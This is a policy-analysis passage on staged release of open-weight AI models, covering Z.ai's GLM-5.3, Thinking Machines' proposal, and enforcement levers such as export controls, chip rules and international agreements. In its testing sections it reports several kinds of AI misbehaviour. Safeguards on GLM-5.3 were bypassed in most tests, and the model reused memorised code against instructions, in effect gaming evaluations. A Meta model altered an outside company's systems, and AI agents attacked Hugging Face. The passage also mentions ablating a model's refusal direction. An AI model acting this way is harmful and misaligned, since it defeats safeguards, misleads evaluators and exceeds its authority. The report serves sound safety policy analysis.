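Z.ai's schedule for GLM-5.3 came closest to the full sequence. On 14 August the company announced that selected security partners would test the model in controlled settings, and that it would publish the weights in about two weeks. Tse and colleagues describe the order as partners first, then wider access and the paid service, then the weights. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai also published a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters, while the weights of the full 753-billion-parameter model were still due.

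Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that the protections Z.ai added included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying weights. Concordia AI later wrote its risk framework with Z.ai, so it is not a neutral judge of the company's practice.

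The partners' published results mostly concern other people's software. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security firms including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Working with Z.ai, they confirmed 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS, and rated more than 1,000 of them as medium or high risk. Z.ai reported the flaws to China's national vulnerability databases. According to Axios, the company also offered to scan the code of volunteers who maintain open-source projects.

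These results came out with the announcement, so the testing was done before the two weeks began. Around that time, Z.ai's public ledger listed 53 of the flaws as disclosed and 2,383 as under embargo. An embargoed flaw may already have a fix, but two weeks is a short time to fix so many flaws and distribute the fixes, and anyone with the weights could look for the same flaws.

### Thinking Machines' proposal

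Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* gives a fuller argument for staging. The company, which has released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, argues that a safe release depends on both the model and how well prepared defenders and researchers are. At each step, it says, a developer should choose "the most open option the evidence supports". The steps need not end in public weights, but a model held back today may become safe to release once defences improve.

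The proposal gives each group a different kind of early access:

- Defenders use the hosted model to find weaknesses and patch their systems.
- Vetted defenders fine-tune it to build protective tools. The winners of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws.
- Vetted safety researchers examine the model's internals.
- The public uses a monitored service, so the company can see patterns of misuse before it gives up control.

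Experience with open models supports letting researchers see a model's internals. Studying these models taught researchers that refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of an answer, and that changing a single direction in a model's internal activity can stop the model from refusing. Thinking Machines compares such work to crash-testing cars.

The second and third kinds of access need more than an ordinary chat service. Thinking Machines' Tinker product lets customers fine-tune a model with their own data and training methods while the weights stay on the company's computers. This keeps the controls of a hosted service, but the company admits that fine-tuning allows worse misuse than a plain hosted model. It also has a commercial interest in this step, though other developers could offer a similar service. The company plans to fund outside work on defences through grants, and wants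 stages to move fast enough that defenders are not preparing for an obsolete model.

The other half of the proposal is research on separating dangerous skills from general ability. Thinking Machines suspects the two are only partly linked, though many people in the field assume that a smarter model inevitably becomes better at dangerous tasks. Much dangerous biology consists of specific laboratory findings, such as which reagents and conditions work. A model learns these from particular documents and could not easily deduce them. The company therefore sees promise in filtering training data, but accepts that a model that reasons well might work out what the developer removed, and that dangerous knowledge may be too hard to separate from ordinary knowledge.

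Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, so the model's hacking ability did not come from general intelligence alone, although its model card calls the ability "emergent" and records that it grew faster than Z.ai expected. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the surprise was how much better the model also became at turning flaws into attacks. A developer might therefore limit a model's hacking ability by not training for it, but training a model to help defenders find flaws will probably make it better at attacking too.

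Thinking Machines staff tested the company's models for dangerous knowledge, compliance with harmful requests, and responses to harmful text, images and audio in 17 languages. Four outside organisations had early access: Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. The company also made fine-tuned versions that complied with harmful requests, and found that they gave no new help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open-weight models gave.

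Thinking Machines published Inkling's weights on that evidence. The decision was relatively easy because people could already download models at least as capable in the dangerous areas. Inkling is therefore a fair example of how the company tests models, but it reveals little about how well staged release works, since staging is meant for models that go beyond what is already public. The proposal also doesn't resolve the hardest questions, including what evidence should justify each step and how to measure whether defenders are ready. The company has promised a more detailed version with conditions for stopping.

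### A date or a milestone

Z.ai and Moonshot waited for a fixed time. The main advantage of a set date is that everyone can plan for it and see whether the developer kept to it, but defenders may not be ready when it arrives. Suppose software makers can ship fixes for 100 of GLM-5.3's 1,000 more serious flaws each week. After two weeks, they would have fixed a fifth of them. Waiting until they had fixed 90 per cent would have taken nine weeks, and users would have needed more time to install the fixes.

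The right kind of milestone depends on why the developer is waiting. People can meet a condition such as "most users have installed the patches" without any change to the model. But a model that fails the condition "the model cannot take over a defended network" in August will still fail it in October, so the developer has to retrain it or decide that better defences have made the ability tolerable.

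Milestones can also delay a release indefinitely. The maker of an abandoned program may never fix it, and a developer that would rather keep its model closed could choose a target nobody can reach. A workable rule might combine the two approaches by setting a minimum wait, a short list of measurable conditions, and a date by which the developer must either publish the weights or explain which condition remains unmet. It should also cover what happens if a rival publishes an equivalent model first, since the remaining conditions would then protect far fewer people.

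### Leaks and rivals

Early recipients can leak the weights. Meta gave Llama 1 only to approved researchers in 2023, and the files were on public websites within about a week. If each of *n* recipients has an independent chance *p* of losing control of the files during the window, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 per cent, the chance of a leak is 10 per cent for 10 recipients, 39 per cent for 50 and 87 per cent for 200. Widening the group protects more systems but makes the head start more likely to end early. Commey's estimate of whether a window succeeds leaves out leaks from recipients, so it is too optimistic when recipients hold the files. Testers who use the model on the developer's machines do not receive the weights, so they cannot leak them, although someone could steal their login details.

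A rival can also end the wait by releasing a comparable model first. In August 2019, two students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own replication of the full-size GPT-2, more than ten weeks before OpenAI released the original. After that, OpenAI's delay withheld only its own version, since anyone who wanted a model of that size could already get one. This becomes more likely the longer the stages last, particularly if the developer has published its methods.

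### Stages that are too short or cannot fail

Two weeks may be too little time to learn much. CAISI finished assessing the previous model, GLM-5.2, 22 days after its release, which is longer than the two weeks between Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 and the release of its weights. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared on 17 September, 34 days after the announcement and about three weeks after the weights. Anthropic's appeared 46 days after the announcement. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its evaluation on 30 October, after 77 days, and found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

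Some of these findings would have been useful before release. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular. The model refused none of the 13 multistage attacks and completed three at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

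Irregular also found that, in a test of finding flaws planted in open-source code, GLM-5.3 drew on memorised code in about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In separate tests, the model kept reproducing memorised code after Irregular told it not to. A tester who counts only correct answers could therefore overestimate how well the model finds unfamiliar flaws, and would miss that it does not follow instructions.

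Outside testers may have been slow partly because they lacked early access. AISI and CAISI produced their preliminary results on K3 in a week, so even a short stage can be useful if it includes the right testers from the first day. More thorough testing takes longer, and a developer that cannot wait for it should at least treat the preliminary results as incomplete.

The last failure is testing that could not have changed the decision. Z.ai announced a release date for GLM-5.3's weights before the evaluation was over, and published them roughly on time. The model card contains pages of benchmark scores but no account of what the two weeks of testing found or what Z.ai changed as a result. The tests may have led to improvements, but outsiders cannot tell whether any result would have stopped the release. Moonshot also kept to its date after the joint test of K3. The test gave Moonshot some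 grounds to continue, since K3 was well behind the closed frontier, but it also showed that K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in that area. Under DeepSeek's later tiers, K3 would have needed a red-line analysis before release.

*Staged release* suggests that extra stages add little if a model is only slightly better than existing ones, or if the developer already tests thoroughly and blocks misuse well. They matter more when a model is a large advance or the developer's own tests are unreliable. In those cases, the developer should write down before each stage which results would stop the next one, then publish that list with the actual results.

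## Who could enforce a delay, and what they cannot reach

A developer that delays its own release can change its mind at any time, and it has no power over its rivals. Someone else has to enforce a delay that covers several developers. Governments have most of the means to do this, though chip suppliers, hosting sites and courts matter too.

| Lever | Whom it binds | When it works | What it leaves untouched |
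|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' promises | The companies that make them | Before release | Assembly from anyone else's weights; all training by outsiders |
| Government testing | Developers under that government or selling in its market | Before release | Assembly from weights already public; training by exempt groups |
| Export controls on weights | Companies under that government | Before weights or access cross a border | Assembly from foreign weights; training abroad |
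| Chip and cloud controls | Chip sellers, data-centre owners and their customers | Before and during a large training run | Assembly on hardware people already have; small training runs |
| Action against distillation | Customers of closed models | While they collect answers | Assembly; training that does not copy a closed model |
| Rules for hosting sites | Websites and cloud companies | When someone downloads or runs a model | Saved copies and training on private machines |
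| Liability | Anyone a court can identify and make pay | After harm, though the threat may deter earlier | Anonymous, foreign or poor builders of every kind |
| International agreement | States that sign, and companies under them | Whenever the text specifies | Builders in other states; groups too small to notice |

None of these measures can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Development run by AI agents is also hard to single out. Authorities can reach it mostly through the model the agents use or the chips they run on, so a small group with downloaded weights and its own hardware escapes nearly all of these measures.

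### Promises and government tests

Companies can make promises much faster than legislatures can pass laws. In September 2026 Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government backs them with serious penalties. An evaluator without such backing could report that a company was about to publish dangerous weights, but could not stop the release.

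AI companies made broader promises on 29 September, when they signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The list includes no Chinese developer, although Chinese developers make the best open-weight models.

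The US government reviews models before release under a separate voluntary programme. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) wrote in August that the review apparently excludes open-weight models, partly because of a campaign by Nvidia and a start-up lobby. In a post on X, Amodei described reports that the government would test open-weight models as they approached the frontier. MacCarthy called the programme secretive and Amodei had not yet seen its details, so neither account settles whether it covers open-weight models.

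MacCarthy argues that pre-release testing should cover open-weight models. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during a security test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. The fact that more people will be able to run version 1.2 is no reason to test it less carefully. A common objection is that users can strip an open model's safeguards in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models by distilling or fine-tuning them, but this reply is weak because a closed model's provider can suspend the user's account. A better answer is to test the model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

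In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed compulsory tests modelled on aviation safety. Outside testers would examine large models for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks. Reversing a release works only for a closed model, so a test of open weights has to finish before publication. The test for automated research comes closer than anything else in these proposals to addressing AI-run building directly, but it would cover only models large enough to require testing.

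Congress had not required such tests by early December 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill for January, when their party takes control of both houses. The bill would still need the president's signature.

### Duties in the European Union

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers must do both, even when the Act excuses them from writing technical documentation. Developers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers must also run safety tests on models that pose systemic risk, whether or not the weights are public.

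The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall of open weights would reach only the developer's own files. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, The National Law Review reported. Those duties are separate from the ones for general-purpose models.

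The duties apply to foreign developers too, so a Chinese company that offers its weights in Europe has to meet them, but collecting a fine from a company with no European business would be difficult. The Act also sets no waiting period, so a developer that has done the required tests and reduced the risks can publish on the same day.

Most people who assemble a system from downloaded weights take on none of a model developer's duties. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less.

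### Export controls on weights

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly it can cut off a closed model. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a Commerce Department directive of 12 June that required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. The department cited undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

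Nobody could do the same to a published model. US export rules generally do not cover software and technology that are already public. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted open ones, and the Trump administration withdrew it before companies had to comply. An order to stop an American developer from publishing weights might also fail in court. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a US appeals court held that the constitutional right to free speech protects computer source code, but the ruling does not settle whether that right also protects weights.

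US export law has even less power over weights that a Chinese company publishes from China. Only Beijing can stop their publication, and the export controls it drafted in October might give it another way to do so. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, of which chips are the most obvious.

### Chips and rented computers

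Chip controls delay a model's training rather than its release, so they work without the developer's consent. Anthropic argued in July that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, because it makes too few of its own. Restricting chip sales would therefore hinder the training of models that US law cannot otherwise reach.

Chinese developers had got round the restrictions by renting American chips in other countries. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington, in his September essay, to crack down on this practice and on smuggling. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

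The rule could have a large effect on open-weight releases. The Business Times cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas computing power entirely. Suppose each of its models arrives three months behind the best closed one. With a release every six months, the lag grows to nine months before the next release and averages six. With a release every year, it grows to 15 months and averages nine. This would lengthen the overall release lag only if no other open developer filled the gap. Z.ai and DeepSeek would both try, though they face the same rule.

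On 3 December, Congress was still considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three measures that Amodei supports. As introduced, the Chip Security Act would require a way to confirm where exported chips are, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales to rival states, and the MATCH Act would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment. Location checks would help against smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December that smugglers were probably moving computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported.

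None of these controls would have stopped a small American project such as Marin, or the people who pooled their chips to train Covenant-72B. They don't prevent people from assembling advanced AI on computers they already own. They apply equally to harmless and dangerous models, so a Chinese developer of medical software loses computing power too.

### Action against distillation

The provider of a closed model can limit distillation by watching for customers who send huge numbers of systematic prompts and closing their accounts. Governments can also penalize companies that use false identities to avoid detection. The July dispute over open weights revealed broad agreement on acting against unlawful, large-scale copying, so restricting distillation is one of the politically easier options.

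Enforcing account rules works only while a follower is collecting answers from a developer's model. Afterwards, the follower has a dataset that it can keep or share. If it trains a model on those answers and publishes the weights, anyone can distil that model without an account. Stricter enforcement can therefore slow the first copy but has little effect on later ones. It has no effect on a follower that improves its model mainly by reinforcement learning on its own tasks.

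MacCarthy reports that some US officials suggested restricting Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for alleged distillation. This would cut the developers' foreign sales and might discourage future distillation, but it would not undo any that has already occurred. It would also hurt American businesses that use those models lawfully.

### Hosting sites and courts

The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, thinks a government could not effectively ban an open-weight model that had failed its tests. People around the world share weights within minutes of their release, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy answers that most people get models from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which a US ban can reach. MacCarthy thinks a ban would drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary users would rarely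 look, much as laws against guns and child abuse images reduce harm without being perfectly enforced.

Both are partly right, depending on the size of the model. Casual users cannot run Kimi K3 without renting a cluster, so a ban on hosting it would keep it from most of them, although foreign companies could still offer it. A ban would do far less to restrict a model that fits on a laptop, because people can share it on a memory stick. The comparison with guns is also flawed, because guns cannot be copied for free. Alibaba's site ModelScope, which is outside American jurisdiction, hosts many of the same models as Hugging Face.

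Courts work more slowly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with safety laws. A developer that expects to pay for foreseeable misuse has a reason to wait and test. But it can pay no more than it owns. If a company worth $5 billion contributed to $100 billion of damage, it could cover only 5 per cent, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it far too little reason for caution. Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer would want to see test results before release.

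Proving fault is also harder with open weights. By the time of an attack, one person may have removed the model's safeguards, another fine-tuned it and a third built the agent harness. The attacker may be the only one who clearly broke the law, and the hardest to find. Liability mainly influences large developers with assets in the country where the harm occurs, and hardly affects a foreign start-up or an anonymous volunteer.

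### When the leaders slow down and the followers do not

These levers all act on followers or on releases, but a second group of proposals would slow the leading developers themselves. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the signatories a day later, and Willison later recorded 1,324. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz) cites a count that put the signatories at about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's, though many were senior.

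The letter's concern is that no company or country wants to slow down alone. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet, and it does not mention open weights. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem. Every laboratory might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows down alone loses its lead.

In his September essay, Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. AI was improving faster because it had begun to help build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps. Each company admits outside evaluators, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments then try to reach agreements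 with authoritarian ones. The second step needs government support because some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.

The November essay adds five principles for legislation: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a government power to block models whose safeguards are too weak for their capabilities. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly better model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. It also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment.

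Slowing closed developers can shorten the lag before open-weight models catch up, which is the time defenders have to prepare. Suppose closed developers would reach a dangerous capability in January, and an open-weight model would match it in May. Defenders would have four months. If the closed developers slow down and reach it in March, but the open developers still reach it in May, defenders have only two. If the open developers depend heavily on the closed developers' methods and their models' answers, the open-weight model might slip to July, which restores the four months. The actual effect is probably somewhere between these two cases, but nobody has measured it.

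In his post on X, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's preferred form of pacing would help open weights, because it would restrain the very best models without constraining developers who are catching up. But both essays combine efforts at cooperation with continued export controls, which would slow Chinese developers by limiting their chips. American open-weight developers would stay unrestricted until they neared the frontier.

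The six-week delay would hardly change how far Chinese models lag behind US ones, though it looks large beside that gap. US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead, according to a passage from the November essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

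In the same modelling, a longer waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If no follower slowed down, that delay could erase a four-month lead. Leavy (2026) objects to pacing for this reason in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, also starts from the short lead but concludes that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international agreement, because making AI safe enough would take many years of slowdown.

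It is also unclear how much the leading companies have slowed. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in early November that, by one group's assessment, Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year before. Parekh notes that OpenAI paused training its most capable models in September, and that its leaders later called in an essay for shared limits on how capable AI becomes. The leaders did not say in the essay who would enforce those limits.

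*An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026) proposes the reverse of a release delay. Any model a company offers to the public would have to be open-weight from the first day, while unreleased models would stay private. Gold thinks this would slow AI development, presumably because companies would earn less from models that anyone could host and so have less to spend on the next ones. The rule would reduce the leaders' advantage, but it would also end defenders' head start unless companies gave them access before release. Companies might respond by keeping their best models internal.

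### Whether the United States and China could agree on release testing

Beijing could immediately stop its own developers from publishing weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that it has the legal and other means. Beijing evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or K3 an unacceptable risk. In a speech in July, Xi Jinping encouraged open source and sharing, but he then called for "security and controllability" and closed by urging better measures against loss of control. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

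Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change this, because China already monitors its internet closely and few individuals can afford the hardware that the most capable models need. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. But open releases have brought Chinese developers prestige and foreign users. They also suit companies that lack the chips to serve every customer themselves, so American chip controls give Chinese companies another reason to publish weights.

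The argument that the United States and China could reach an agreement rests on their shared interests. MacCarthy notes that the two countries already cooperate against child abuse networks and online scam centres, and argues that they could do the same on AI if the goals were narrow and technical. Washington could make safety testing a condition of selling any model in the United States, which would give Chinese developers something to gain. MacCarthy writes that Washington gives up that incentive by leaving open models out of its own review. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends using the countries' AI dialogue to write joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them. According to Amodei's November essay, the White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

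Others see little chance of China joining a pause. China's Foreign Ministry called the warning in Amodei's September essay fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026), which also described the essay's support for continued chip restrictions. It is hard to ask a country to slow down for everyone's safety while also trying to keep it behind. On 6 December, Amodei wrote that the chances of China joining a global pause were "very low", though "we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He also wrote that the US industry should not pause without China.

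A pause is much harder to agree on than release testing. To verify a pause, inspectors would have to find secret training runs, whereas everyone can see a published model, and either country could download it and repeat the tests. Moonshot has already let British and American government testers examine K3 before publishing its weights. An agreement could start with each country testing its own developers' models and exchanging summaries, so that neither had to give unreleased weights to a rival.

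Even this would be difficult to apply to hacking. Both governments have reasons to hide what their best models can do, and a tester who finds a new way to attack software may prefer to keep it secret. The two sides would also need a common red line, which American companies have not agreed on among themselves. Violations would be easy to spot but impossible to reverse, so the penalties would have to deter the first one. Developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, would be bound only if their governments joined.
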